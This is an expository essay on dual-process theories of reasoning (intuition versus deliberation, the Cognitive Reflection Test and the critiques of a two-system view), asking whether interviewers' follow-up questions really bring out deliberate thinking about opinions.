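# Intuition, deliberation and follow-up questions: dual-process theory in studies of human reasoning and belief change

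## Fast and slow thinking, and the case for asking a second question

Dual-process theories in psychology hold that people think in two ways, one fast and effortless, the other slow and laborious. Psychologists have used them since the 1970s to explain how people reason, judge and decide, and in particular why capable people get easy problems wrong. Researchers who interview people about their opinions have inferred from these theories that if a first answer tends to come from fast thinking, a second question may bring out slow thinking.

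The best-known illustration is an arithmetic problem. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Nearly everyone thinks of 10 cents. Kahneman (2003), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, attributed this to the fact that $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and 10 cents, and 10 cents is about the right size for the answer.

The answer of 10 cents is wrong. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05, for a total of $1.10. In algebra, with x for the price of the ball in dollars, x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, trace the usual error to a simpler equation, x + 1.00 = 1.10, which results from reading "a dollar more than the ball" as "a dollar".

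A wrong answer that comes to mind this easily is called a lure. Intuition produces it, running by itself once triggered and without using working memory, the limited capacity to hold and manipulate information in mind for a few seconds. Checking the sum takes deliberation, which uses working memory because a person has to suppose that the ball costs 10 cents, remember that while working out the price of the bat, and compare the total with $1.10. Kahneman therefore thought it safe to predict that people would make more errors on the problem while trying to remember a list of words.

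Most tasks do not set the two kinds of thinking against each other as clearly as the bat-and-ball problem does. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) gives an example of each kind working on its own. People recognise their maths teacher at the classroom door immediately, however dull or tired they are. No number comes to mind for the square root of 19,163, and only someone who knows a method and is willing to apply it will arrive at 138.43. In the bat-and-ball problem, intuition and deliberation lead to different answers, so a researcher can often guess from the answer whether the person stopped to check. Of the students Frederick tested, 47 of 93 at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got it wrong. Kahneman concluded that they had not checked, and that people in general monitor their own thinking only laxly.

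### The Cognitive Reflection Test

Frederick combined the problem with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test, or CRT, which researchers score by counting the correct answers. The second problem says that five machines make five widgets in five minutes and asks how long a hundred machines would take to make a hundred widgets. The answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time. The lure is 100 minutes. In the third problem, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and the question is when it covered half the lake. The answer is day 47, one doubling earlier. The lure is day 24, which comes from halving 48.

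Over 26 months Frederick collected the scores of 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. They solved an average of 1.24 of the three problems. A third solved none and 17 per cent solved all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where scores were highest, slightly fewer than half solved all three.

Frederick had several reasons to think that the lure comes to mind first, even in people who reject it. Wrong answers were mostly the lure. People who gave the right answer had often written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out next to the 5, but never the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 per cent of other people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 per cent, presumably because they had been tempted by the wrong answer themselves. People also did much better on a version with awkward numbers, in which a banana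 and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more. No answer springs to mind, so people have to calculate that the bagel costs 12 cents.

Figures in *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test* allow a check on how far the lures dominate.

| Problem | Right answer | Lure | Gave the right answer | Gave the lure | Gave another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 5 cents | 10 cents | 28.3% | 68.1% | 2.3% |
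| Machines and widgets | 5 minutes | 100 minutes | 55.0% | 33.1% | 10.0% |
| Lily pads | 47 days | 24 days | 53.0% | 34.9% | 8.0% |

On the bat-and-ball problem, about 97% of wrong answers were the lure. The share was closer to 80% on the other two problems, which makes them less clean examples of people falling for a lure, because some people made other mistakes.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that someone failed to deliberate. Frederick held that noticing the error is practically equivalent to solving the problem, since nearly everyone who avoids answering 10 cents gets the correct answer, 5 cents. But *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* suggests that the test may partly measure skill with numbers, so some researchers prefer questions without arithmetic. The clickbait study *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*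 used a set of these by Thomson and Oppenheimer. In one, a runner overtakes the person in second place and is now second, though "first" comes to mind.

### Where the theories came from

The idea that people have two ways of thinking is ancient, and writers in many fields have arrived at it independently. In the psychology of reasoning, it goes back to a 1975 paper by Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans on Wason's selection task, a puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. In his later history of the subject, *Reasoning, Biases and Dual Processes*, Evans credits Wason's puzzles with giving rise to the first dual-process theory of reasoning and complains that Wason has had too little recognition for it.

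In an interview for Social Science Space's *Paper to Advance Debate on Dual-Process Theories Genuinely Advanced Debate* (2024), Evans distinguished earlier dual-process theories, in which deliberation rationalises an answer that intuition has already given, from later ones, in which deliberation can replace that answer with a better one. People who ask follow-up questions hoping to hear considered views are relying on the later theories.

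Steven Sloman's *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning* (1996) describes one system that associates things that are similar or tend to occur together, and another that applies rules to symbols. The two can reach different answers to the same problem at the same time. Researchers were by then giving the two kinds of thinking many different names, and Evans's *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition* (2008) lists fourteen pairs, including "experiential" and "rational", "heuristic" and "systematic", and "impulsive" and "reflective". Keith Stanovich proposed "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999 to avoid favouring any one theory, though Kahneman credits the labels to a paper Stanovich wrote with Richard West a year later.

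In *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick (2002) adopted the two labels and combined them with an account of intuitive error they called attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one without noticing the switch. The bat-and-ball problem first appeared in the same chapter. Kahneman gave his Nobel lecture that December, and his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* brought the idea to general readers. Osman's *A Case Study* (2013) links much of the theories' success to the lecture and the book.

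Many studies outside the psychology of reasoning cite a later paper, Evans and Stanovich's *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). By then both men had dropped the terms "System 1" and "System 2", because they suggest that the mind contains exactly two systems, and had returned to the older "Type 1" and "Type 2" processing, which correspond to intuition and deliberation. They also disagreed with Sloman about timing, since his two systems run in parallel and compete. In the default-interventionist model, which Evans and Stanovich share with Kahneman and Frederick, intuition first produces a default answer, and deliberation may or may not then intervene. This second model makes follow-up questions appealing because it describes the order an interviewer hopes for, a quick answer followed by a considered one.

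None of these authors believes that intuition is always wrong. Kahneman's examples of good intuition are the chess master who glances at a stranger's board and announces mate in three, and the experienced nurse who picks up faint signs of heart failure. Evans uses the term "normative fallacy" for the belief that intuition necessarily leads to bias and deliberation to correct answers.

### How experimenters find out what a prompt does

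A deliberation prompt is anything an experimenter does to get participants to deliberate more, such as telling them to think carefully, asking for reasons, enforcing a delay, paying for right answers or giving a short training course. A follow-up question is also a deliberation prompt when an interviewer asks it for this purpose.

To learn what a prompt does, the experimenter also needs a control group of people who do not receive it. The experimenter assigns people to the groups at random, so that on average the groups differ only in whether they receive the prompt. Boissin and colleagues, for example, studied how explaining the bat-and-ball problem to people affects their reasoning. In their first main study, they randomly assigned 49 people to receive the explanation and 50 to a control group, which worked through two sets of problems with no explanation in between. A few people who meet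 such problems repeatedly work out the solution for themselves, and without a control group the researchers would have credited the explanation for their improvement.

A manipulation check is a separate measurement of whether the prompt had its intended immediate effect. Boissin and colleagues ran theirs as a preliminary study with 104 people. At first, 21.2 per cent solved the original problem. After reading a few lines of explanation, 68.3 per cent solved a matching problem about a banana and an apple. The check had no control group, so practice may account for a little of the gain, but hardly for most of it, because most people keep answering 10 cents even when they see the problem repeatedly.

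The check matters a good deal for follow-up questions. If an interviewer asks people to explain their opinion and the opinion doesn't change, they may have deliberated and found no reason to change it, or they may have just repeated it at greater length without deliberating. To tell which happened, the researcher needs some independent sign of deliberation, such as the time people took or their success on problems with lures.

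Then there is the size of the effect. A test of statistical significance shows whether a difference is larger than chance would readily produce, and with thousands of participants even a trivial difference can pass. An effect size shows how large the difference is. The commonest one for comparing two groups is Cohen's d:

d = (mean of the prompted group − mean of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

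The standard deviation is, roughly, the typical distance between one person's score and the group's average. If people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, and the control group averages 60 and the prompted group 65, with a standard deviation of 20, then d is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the prompted group will score higher than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the prompt had no effect. By a convention from the statistician Jacob Cohen, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Researchers also use other measures. Boissin and colleagues, for example, report the gain in their preliminary study as r = 0.69, on a scale whose maximum is 1.

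### The inference in five steps

Watching a friend answer "10 cents", hear "are you sure?" and then do the sum makes a persuasive case for asking a second question. Interviewers apply the same lesson to opinions. In a recent example, *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether language models can predict what a particular person believes and how that person's beliefs would change, so they needed a record of real people's reasoning. Participants filled in a questionnaire on healthcare, surveillance or zoning. A chatbot then interviewed them in 8 to 20 questions and answers, choosing its follow-ups based on what they had already said. Li and colleagues state that these sustained follow-up questions probe "deliberate, System 2 style reasoning", citing Kahneman's 2011 book and Evans and Stanovich.

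Written out in full, the inference behind such a practice has five steps.

1. **Deliberation is a distinct kind of thinking.** It differs from intuition in kind, so there is something particular for a question to bring out.
2. **A first answer usually comes from intuition.** Otherwise the second question would add nothing of a new sort, since the person would have deliberated already.
3. **A follow-up question makes the person deliberate.** Having to explain or reconsider an answer sets off thinking that would not have happened unasked.
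4. **What the person then says reports that deliberation.** The words on the transcript describe the thinking that led to the answer.
5. **A later change in stated belief is its effect.** The person now answers differently because of having deliberated, and for no other reason.

A study may need only some of these steps. Li and colleagues treat what participants said as a record of their reasoning, which takes them as far as the fourth step. They measured belief change separately, using the questionnaire to ask how a person's view would shift under a new condition, such as a rule that camera footage be kept for only two days. Researchers need the fifth step when they ask for the same opinion before and after a round of questioning and attribute the difference to deliberation.

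In the bat-and-ball problem, an observer has evidence on most of these points. The lure, the tempting wrong answer of 10 cents, is a sign of intuition. A crossed-out 10 beside a 5 shows which answer came first, and anyone can verify that the second is better. An opinion about surveillance cameras has no lure and no agreed right answer. The researcher knows that one statement came early and another came after a question, and must infer from this what kind of thinking produced each.

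Each step can also fail on its own. A question may prompt real deliberation that the person's spoken reasons describe poorly, and a person may change their belief after questioning because the interviewer seemed to want them to. The following sections therefore examine the steps one at a time, in this order.

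## What makes a piece of thinking deliberate

The first step of the inference holds that deliberation differs from intuition in kind, so a researcher who relies on it needs to know what the difference is. Evans and Stanovich define the difference by very few features. Intuition is autonomous, meaning it runs by itself once triggered, and only deliberation requires working memory. Deliberation also involves cognitive decoupling, Stanovich's term for holding a supposition apart from what one believes. They treat the other features usually listed as typical correlates, which often accompany one kind of thinking but can be absent in a particular case.

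| Status | Intuition (Type 1) | Deliberation (Type 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Defining | Does not require working memory | Requires working memory |
| Defining | Autonomous | Cognitive decoupling, mental simulation |
| Correlate | Fast | Slow |
| Correlate | High capacity | Limited capacity |
| Correlate | Parallel | Serial |
| Correlate | Nonconscious | Conscious |
| Correlate | Biased answers | Correct answers |
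| Correlate | Tied to context | Abstract |
| Correlate | Automatic | Controlled |
| Correlate | Associative | Rule-based |
| Correlate | Decisions from experience | Decisions from weighing consequences |
| Correlate | Independent of cognitive ability | Correlated with cognitive ability |

It is easiest to notice that a mental process is autonomous when you try to stop it. Kahneman points out in *Of 2 Minds*, a magazine reprint of the first chapter of his 2011 book, that people cannot help understanding a simple sentence in their own language or thinking of Paris when someone mentions the capital of France.

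Decoupling, which is less familiar, is needed to answer Li and colleagues' question about a rule that camera footage be kept for only two days. A person has to imagine the rule in force and follow its consequences while remembering that no such rule exists. Without decoupling, they might come away believing that the footage is really deleted after two days.

In their earlier definitions, Evans emphasised working memory and Stanovich emphasised decoupling. They consider the two compatible, partly because Stanovich links decoupling to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and people with a larger working memory tend to do better on tests of fluid intelligence. But this correlation doesn't establish that every task that occupies working memory also involves supposing something.

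Working memory is the easier of the two to test. Giving people a string of digits to remember should impair deliberation but leave intuition intact. Evans and Stanovich cite experiments of this sort on syllogisms. In one syllogism, the premises are that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion is that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises could still hold if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes. Across three experiments, 71 per cent of people accepted this argument, but only 10 per cent accepted one of the same form which concluded that some millionaires are not rich people.

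When people have to answer such problems quickly, or while remembering something else, they rely more on what they believe and less on logic. If the time limit or memory task only made the problems harder, people would guess more, and both belief and logic would influence their answers less. This is good evidence that logical answers to these problems need working memory and that belief-based answers need much less of it.

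### Why the correlates are unreliable

An interviewer is most likely to judge whether thinking is deliberate by its speed. In his 2008 review, Evans still counted slowness among the core features of deliberation because he thought it followed from the use of working memory. By 2013 he and Stanovich had reclassified it as a correlate, and Evans listed the belief that fast thinking must be intuitive as a common fallacy about dual-process theories. Forst and colleagues (2025) note the same criticism of definitions based on speed or effort, that neither feature appears consistently.

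Consciousness doesn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of thinking either, since both have conscious and nonconscious aspects. A person who thinks of 10 cents is aware of the answer but not of how it arose.

Whether an answer is correct depends a good deal on the environment. Intuition does well in what Evans and Stanovich call a "benign" environment, which offers useful cues that people have had plenty of practice with and contains nobody trying to exploit those who rely on intuition. In a "hostile" environment, the familiar cues are missing or someone has arranged the cues for their own benefit, as advertisers and designers of supermarket layouts do. Laboratory puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem are designed to be hostile, so that research alone would give a poor impression of intuition.

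### Types and modes

Evans and Stanovich divide thinking into two "types", intuition and deliberation, which differ in kind. They call the styles in which people deliberate "modes", and these differ only in degree. Someone who applies a rule in working memory is deliberating whether they do it slowly and carefully, quickly and casually, or anywhere in between. Psychologists measure people's habitual modes with questionnaires such as the Need for Cognition scale, on which people rate how much they enjoy thinking hard.

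Stanovich splits deliberation into two levels. The "algorithmic" level is the ability to keep a supposition in mind without confusing it with reality, which intelligence tests measure fairly well. The "reflective" level consists of the goals and habits that govern how people use that ability. Equally intelligent people differ in whether they collect information before making up their minds, look for other points of view, and hold opinions only as strongly as the evidence warrants.

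Interviewers who ask for a "considered" view usually want one reached by deliberation rather than intuition. A follow-up question may start a person deliberating, or it may make someone who was already deliberating do so more carefully. The transcript could look the same in both cases. The inference fits only the first case, because its second step assumes that the original answer was intuitive.

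The distinction between types also explains why Evans and Stanovich gave up the terms "System 1" and "System 2". "System 1" was the more misleading term because intuition has many sources, including inborn perceptual abilities, some emotional reactions, associations that people pick up without noticing, and rules they have practised until they can apply them without thinking. Stanovich came to prefer "the autonomous set of systems". Evans conceded in 2008 that a sceptic might find only one firm basis for all the theories, the distinction between a conscious working memory and everything else.

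Some writers also used the labels "System 1" and "System 2" for an ancient mind that humans share with other animals and a newer, distinctively human one, while others, including Kahneman, meant little more than two types of processing. The terms "Type 1" and "Type 2" don't imply any account of how the mind evolved, or that intuitive answers have much in common beyond being autonomous. An interviewer who establishes that an answer was intuitive still doesn't know whether it came from prejudice or from twenty years' experience.

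### Kahneman's System 2

Kahneman kept the labels but used them more loosely. He calls the two systems "fictitious characters" and uses sentences like "System 2 calculates products" as shorthand for some facts about mental arithmetic: people do it voluntarily and with effort, their pupils dilate, and they shouldn't try it while turning left into dense traffic.

The only feature Kahneman finds in all System 2 operations is that they need attention and are disrupted when it is drawn away. This criterion is close to requiring working memory, but it covers more. His examples include bracing for the starter's gun, looking for a woman with white hair, and walking faster than feels natural, which doesn't require supposing anything.

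Kahneman also gives System 2 a part in every explicit judgement. In his Nobel lecture, he describes intuition as producing impressions, which become judgements once System 2 endorses them, usually passively. Answering 10 cents is then a failure of both systems, since System 1 produced the answer and System 2 endorsed it. His book gives a similar account, in which System 2 stays in "a comfortable low-effort mode" until something difficult or surprising comes up.

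Kahneman's book and Evans and Stanovich's paper, which Li and colleagues cite for "System 2 style" reasoning, therefore give the phrase different meanings. If System 2 takes part in every explicit judgement, it takes part in the first answer as well as in any reply to a follow-up question. The third step of the inference, that a follow-up question makes the person deliberate, would then be trivially true, whereas on Evans and Stanovich's definition it could be false.

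Kahneman's usage also gives less support to the first step. He explicitly places thoughts on a continuum of how easily they come to mind, with perception at one end and laborious calculation at the other. Evans and Stanovich insist on a difference in kind, which their critics dispute. The inference depends on that difference, so it makes sense to test it against their definition.

### Answering an easier question

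In Kahneman and Frederick's account, attribute substitution happens when something related to the question comes to mind more readily than the answer. For instance, people estimating what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year may judge by how easily they can think of examples.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested for this in 1973 with a description of Tom W., an imaginary graduate student who was clever, orderly, uncreative and not much interested in other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom W. resembled a typical student in each. Another estimated how many students each field had. A third group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom W. was to be studying them. This group also learned that the description came from personality tests of doubtful validity, taken when he was still at school.

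Because the evidence about Tom W. himself was so poor, the psychology students should have relied mainly on the size of the fields. Kahneman and Tversky had written the description to fit the smaller fields, and the rankings for resemblance and size had a correlation of −0.65, where −1 means opposite rankings and 1 means identical ones. Sound judgements of likelihood should therefore have correlated negatively with resemblance. The students' judgements instead had a correlation of 0.97 with resemblance, so they had in effect answered the first group's question.

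A similar experiment concerned Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student with a strong interest in social justice. 89 per cent of people judged her more likely to be a "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" than a "bank teller". This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The psychologist Wim De Neys later timed people on this problem and found that those who avoided the error took longer, and that far fewer avoided it while holding something else in memory. Resisting the substitution therefore takes deliberation in Evans and Stanovich's sense.

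Opinions may work in a similar way. Kahneman and Ritov asked people about 37 public causes, including how important each issue was, how much they would donate, whether they supported political action, and how much moral satisfaction contributing would give them. The answers to all four questions ranked the causes in nearly the same order. Kahneman's explanation is that people answered each question by consulting the same emotional reaction to the cause. The evidence is weaker than for Tom W., since someone who had thought carefully might also give the most money to the causes they considered most important.

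People who make a substitution still understand the question, and Kahneman holds that they correct or drop their answer once they notice the switch. So the wording of a follow-up question could matter a good deal. Suppose a man thinks of his dislike of being watched and says that street cameras won't reduce crime. Asking "Why do you feel that way?" invites him to elaborate on the dislike, while asking "What would happen to the number of burglaries?" at least returns him to the subject of crime.

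### What a second question does in each model

In *On the resolution of conflict in dual process theories of reasoning*, Evans (2007) coined the term "default-interventionist" for models in which an intuitive answer comes first. He calls models like Sloman's, in which the two kinds of thinking compete, "parallel-competitive". The psychologists Seymour Epstein and Arthur Reber also hold theories of this kind. None of these researchers wrote about interviews, but the two kinds of model imply different things about what happens when an interviewer asks a woman whether her town should install cameras, she says "yes", and the interviewer asks whether she is sure.

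In a default-interventionist model, she may not have deliberated yet, and the second question gives her a reason to start. Whether she does depends partly on how right her first answer felt. Valerie Thompson and colleagues found that people who are confident in an initial answer spend less time rethinking it and are less likely to change it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. A follow-up question would then have the least effect on the people most confident in their first answers, including those who are wrong.

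In a parallel-competitive model, she was already deliberating when she said "yes", but her deliberation was either unfinished or overridden by her intuition. The second question gives her more time to deliberate. If she changes her answer, she may add that she felt torn from the beginning. Evans traces many parallel theories to the idea that people learn in two ways and so acquire two stores of knowledge, one of which they can't put into words. If this is also true of attitudes, she could sincerely change her stated view while an older, unstated attitude kept guiding what she does.

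Finding that the first answer keeps some of its appeal doesn't distinguish the two models, since it is compatible with both. Kahneman, who favours a default-interventionist model, compares errors of intuition to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with differently angled fins still look unequal after one has measured them. A better test would be to burden people's memory during the *first* question. On a parallel model, this should alter first answers in general, because deliberation normally contributes to them. On a default-interventionist model, it should affect only the people who would have stopped to think unasked.

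Evans and Stanovich have two objections to parallel models. Intuition is usually much quicker than deliberation, so for the two to compete "the fast horse must wait for the slow horse". And working memory is too limited to use on every question. These arguments are about efficiency, and they are weaker evidence than a direct measurement of timing would be. Evans has also suggested that the two families of theory may describe different things. Both families assume that only deliberation can produce some answers, which De Neys (2022) disputes in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*.

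### Hard cases

Kahneman's prototype of slow thinking is multiplying 17 by 24 in the head. One way is to multiply 17 by 20 to get 340, multiply 17 by 4 to get 68, and add the two to get 408. The person has to remember the 340 while working out the 68, so the task uses working memory. Decoupling is harder to find, because nobody doing the calculation is imagining anything contrary to fact. Evans and Stanovich deal with this by treating decoupling as a feature of all working memory tasks. That extends the term well beyond supposition and makes working memory the main criterion for deliberate thinking.

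Even this example involves some intuition. Most people can see immediately that 12,609 is far too large, and they recall that 7 times 4 is 28 without working it out. Evans holds that deliberation always depends on intuition for a steady supply of material, so deliberation alone rarely produces a whole answer.

A chess master who sees a strong move at a glance has solved a problem that could take a beginner an hour. The move follows the rules of a complicated game and is very probably right, but it is intuitive because practice has made the recognition automatic. If the master then checks the move by imagining the opponent's replies, the checking is deliberate. Gary Klein found a similar sequence among fire officers and paramedics, who typically recognise a situation and recall what to do, and sometimes run through the plan in their heads before acting.

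Stanovich suggests that goals people adopt after reflection can become automatic through repeated use, and the same can happen to opinions. A planner who worked out her views on zoning fifteen years ago may now state them in half a second. Her answer is intuitive, but it is also the product of deliberation, and an interviewer who treats it as only a first reaction will misjudge it.

Searching for a forgotten name is slow and often effortful. Kahneman lists the closest example he gives, searching memory to identify a surprising sound, under System 2. On the stricter definition, whether the search is deliberate depends on how the person does it. Someone who goes through the alphabet and keeps track of the names already rejected is using working memory. If they give up and the name comes to them a minute later, they have taken just as long without deliberating. Interviews contain many pauses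 in which people are only trying to find a word.

A practised slogan is harder to classify because it looks so much like what the interviewer wanted. Suppose the interviewer asks a woman why she supports the cameras, and she replies that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. She has answered a follow-up question with a reason, in a complete sentence. But if she has said it a hundred times, the question may simply have triggered it, much as "bread and" brings "butter" to mind. A longer reply could arise the same way if she has several such sentences and one leads to the next.

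Not every stock phrase is like this. In the social psychologist Shelly Chaiken's theory, people save effort by applying rules of thumb they have learned and stored in memory, and Evans thinks this could be a lazy form of deliberation. The difference is whether the woman applies the saying to the cameras or just repeats it. An interviewer could find out by asking about a case the saying doesn't fit, such as a journalist meeting a confidential source under one of the cameras, though the woman may have a stock reply to that too.

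A man who has already made up his mind may defend his opinion at length. He anticipates objections, imagines what would follow if they were right, and finds an answer to each. This takes working memory and supposition, so it is deliberate by any version of the definition. Pennycook allows for this in a thesis on what triggers deliberation, where he writes that deliberation may take the form of rationalisation, in which a person confirms an intuitive answer after the fact, or of decoupling, in which the person rejects it. He uses "decoupling" more narrowly than Evans and Stanovich, who would also apply the term to the man's imagined objections.

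*Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* takes a similarly broad view and gives deliberation four functions: response control, response generation, response justification, and regulation. A request for reasons calls most directly for justification, which the man can supply without generating an alternative to his opinion.

Research on syllogisms suggests how such one-sidedness comes about. Intuition inclines people to accept a conclusion they already believe. When people deliberate, their beliefs influence which possibilities they look for, so they seek support for some conclusions and counterexamples to others. In studies by Evans and colleagues, even the more able participants limited the influence of their beliefs only when specifically told to reason logically.

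Evans and Stanovich would not call the man's deliberation irrational, because they apply that word only to people, not to processes in the brain. He lacks a habit of looking for evidence against his own view, which is a matter of mode. An interviewer who listens to his argument can fairly conclude that he has deliberated, either just now or in the past, but would need to ask something else to learn whether he has ever seriously considered the other side.

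## Objections to dividing thinking into two kinds

Criticism of dual-process theories has grown along with their popularity, and Evans and Stanovich wrote their 2013 paper to answer it. They open by quoting four critical papers, including one in which the psychologist Magda Osman states that "Evidence used to support dual theories is consistent with single-system accounts." If she is right, the first step of the inference fails as it stands, because an interviewer can't bring out a second kind of thinking that doesn't exist.

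### Too many definitions

The simplest objection is that there are too many theories. Stanovich listed about a dozen in 1999 and 23 by 2004, each with its own names for the two kinds of thinking. The names aren't interchangeable. An experiment showing that people can learn a pattern without being able to describe it supports a distinction between implicit and explicit thinking, but provides little evidence about whether people act on impulse. If researchers count studies of both as evidence for "dual processes", they are using studies of different things to support one idea. Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, concluded that the theories lacked conceptual clarity and rested on too little evidence.

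Evans and Stanovich agree with much of this, and admit that their early attempts to group the theories made matters worse. They reply that a vague family of theories can still contain a precise one, and that critics should test particular theories instead of attacking them all at once.

This is a fair defence of their own definition, which relies on working memory and autonomy, but it doesn't defend looser uses of the terms. The confusion has also persisted, with Güss and Powell (2026) still asking how similar the various terms for the two kinds of thinking are.

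### Features that do not occur together

Another objection concerns the long lists of paired features used to distinguish the two kinds of thinking. It holds that if there are two kinds, the features of each should occur together, so that fast thinking is also effortless and unconscious. In experiments the features often don't occur together, which led Keren and Schul to doubt that the lists describe two systems at all.

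Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer quantified the objection in 2011. Six either/or features can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways. If all thinking divides into two kinds, only two of these combinations should occur, one with all six intuitive features and one with all six deliberate ones. A process that was fast but conscious would be one of the 62 combinations that should not occur.

Evans and Stanovich call this objection a straw man, since they know of no theorist who predicted that the features would align perfectly and doubt that any psychological theory could meet such a standard. A theory of two kinds of thinking needs only one feature that all deliberation has and all intuition lacks. In 1990, Stanovich had made a similar point about reading. Researchers had assumed that if skilled readers can't help recognising a word, they must also recognise it without using mental resources or conscious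 attention, but these turned out to be separate questions.

Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, restate a more radical version of the objection. They consider whether a process is conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable, and say nobody has ever shown that these four features correlate, even imperfectly. One of their examples, quoted in the online essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, is the bat-and-ball problem, where the first answer of 10 cents is the standard example of intuition. They call this answer uncontrollable, as intuition is supposed to be, because no experimenter has found a way to make people think first of 8 or 13 cents instead. But they also call it intentional, as deliberation is supposed to be, because it comes to mind only when someone is trying to solve the problem.

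Pennycook, De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and colleagues replied in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018) that Melnikoff and Bargh were attacking a view that current theorists had already rejected, and that a dual-process theory could rest on a single dichotomy. Melnikoff and Bargh responded with quotations in which the same theorists continued to describe intuition as fast and undemanding and deliberation as slow. They also argued that a theory must make predictions, and that a defining feature provides no basis for them if it correlates with nothing else.

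That last argument would defeat a definition that made no predictions, but defining deliberation by its use of working memory does lead to some. People should give fewer answers that depend on working memory when they have to do a memory task at the same time, and people with a larger working memory should give more of them. The limits of working memory would also explain why deliberation tends to be slow and to proceed one step at a time. Evans and Stanovich therefore do need some of the features to correlate, and they have reasons to expect that they will.

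The quotations are harder to answer, because if theorists who reject the list keep using it, other researchers can hardly be blamed for doing the same. An interviewer who hears a slow, effortful and carefully worded answer has observed some correlates of deliberation, but still has to show that the person used working memory to reach the answer.

### Differences of degree

Osman argues in her 2013 commentary, *A Case Study*, that the evidence fits differences in how much and how carefully people think, and doesn't require two distinct processes. If effort and care vary continuously, any line between intuition and deliberation looks arbitrary.

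Evans and Stanovich reply that the critics have confused types of thinking with modes, the styles in which people deliberate, which can vary continuously. They add that the chance of someone overriding an intuition can also vary continuously, depending on ability and habits, even though the two types are sharply distinct.

So a continuum neither refutes nor supports the theory, and the distinction between intuition and deliberation depends entirely on working memory. Evans and Stanovich's table of features states that intuition doesn't require working memory, but elsewhere in the paper they write that intuitive processes "make minimal demands" on it. A critic could reasonably answer that a minimal demand is the low end of a scale, with multiplying 17 by 4 in the head higher up and multiplying 17 by 24 higher still.

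Decoupling doesn't supply a sharper line, because Evans and Stanovich treat it as part of every working memory task.

### One process that applies different rules

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also proposed an alternative, that people always judge by applying rules, some easy and some hard, whether the judgement feels intuitive or deliberate. One of their examples was belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. Evans and two colleagues had measured it in 1983 with four types of syllogism, and the table shows how often people accepted each.

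| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows from the premises | 89% | 56% |
| Conclusion does not follow | 71% | 10% |

Both logic and belief affect whether people accept a conclusion. Making a conclusion believable raised acceptance by 33 percentage points when the argument was valid and by 61 points when it was invalid. Making the argument valid raised acceptance by 18 points for believable conclusions and 46 points for unbelievable ones. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued that a single system applying two rules, "accept what follows" and "accept what is believable", would produce this pattern whenever the rules conflicted.

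Evans and Stanovich concede that these data show two influences on people's answers but not two processes. They don't accept that calling both influences "rules" makes them the same kind of thinking. Anything a computer can model follows rules in some sense, and two sets of rules may still depend on different mechanisms in the brain.

Evans and Stanovich's evidence for different mechanisms begins with experiments in which time pressure or a memory task made people rely more on belief and less on logic. A defender of the single process can answer that believability is the easier rule to apply, so people use it when they can't apply the harder one. Evans and Stanovich find this answer implausible, given everything else known about the two kinds of response. But it explains the memory experiments well, because an easy rule and a hard rule would produce the same results as intuition and deliberation.

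Differences between people don't settle whether there are two kinds of thinking either. More intelligent people do better on the abstract version of Wason's four-card puzzle, which only about 10 per cent of people solve, but their advantage largely disappears when the cards have certain realistic contents. Evans and Stanovich say this is because people can solve the realistic version by intuition. A single-process theorist would attribute it to an easier rule.

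Defenders of the division have a better argument from brain imaging. When people judge syllogisms, different brain areas are active depending on whether they answer from logic or from belief. Areas of the right prefrontal cortex linked to mental control become active when people override a belief. The neuroscientist Matthew Lieberman points out that if deliberation were just a more intense form of intuition, one might expect more activity in the same areas. He reports activity in different areas, across a wide range of tasks. This is evidence for more than one mechanism but weaker evidence for exactly two, because a rule that is hard to apply could require extra parts of the brain even if thinking didn't divide into two classes. Evans and Stanovich also acknowledge that relatively few such studies existed when they wrote.

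In *Only One?* (2013), a commentary published with Evans and Stanovich's paper, Kruglanski accused them of reviving distinctions they had earlier rejected. He also argued that their default-interventionist model, in which deliberation may step in after an intuitive first answer, resembled the single-process theory they were contesting, which he calls the "unimodel".

An interview question about street cameras shows how similar the two theories are. In Evans and Stanovich's model, a woman's intuitive answer stands unless the question is difficult, new or important enough to engage her working memory. In the unimodel, she applies an easy rule first, then a harder one if she has the motivation and capacity. Both theories predict that she will often stop at her first answer, and that a good follow-up question may prompt her to think further.

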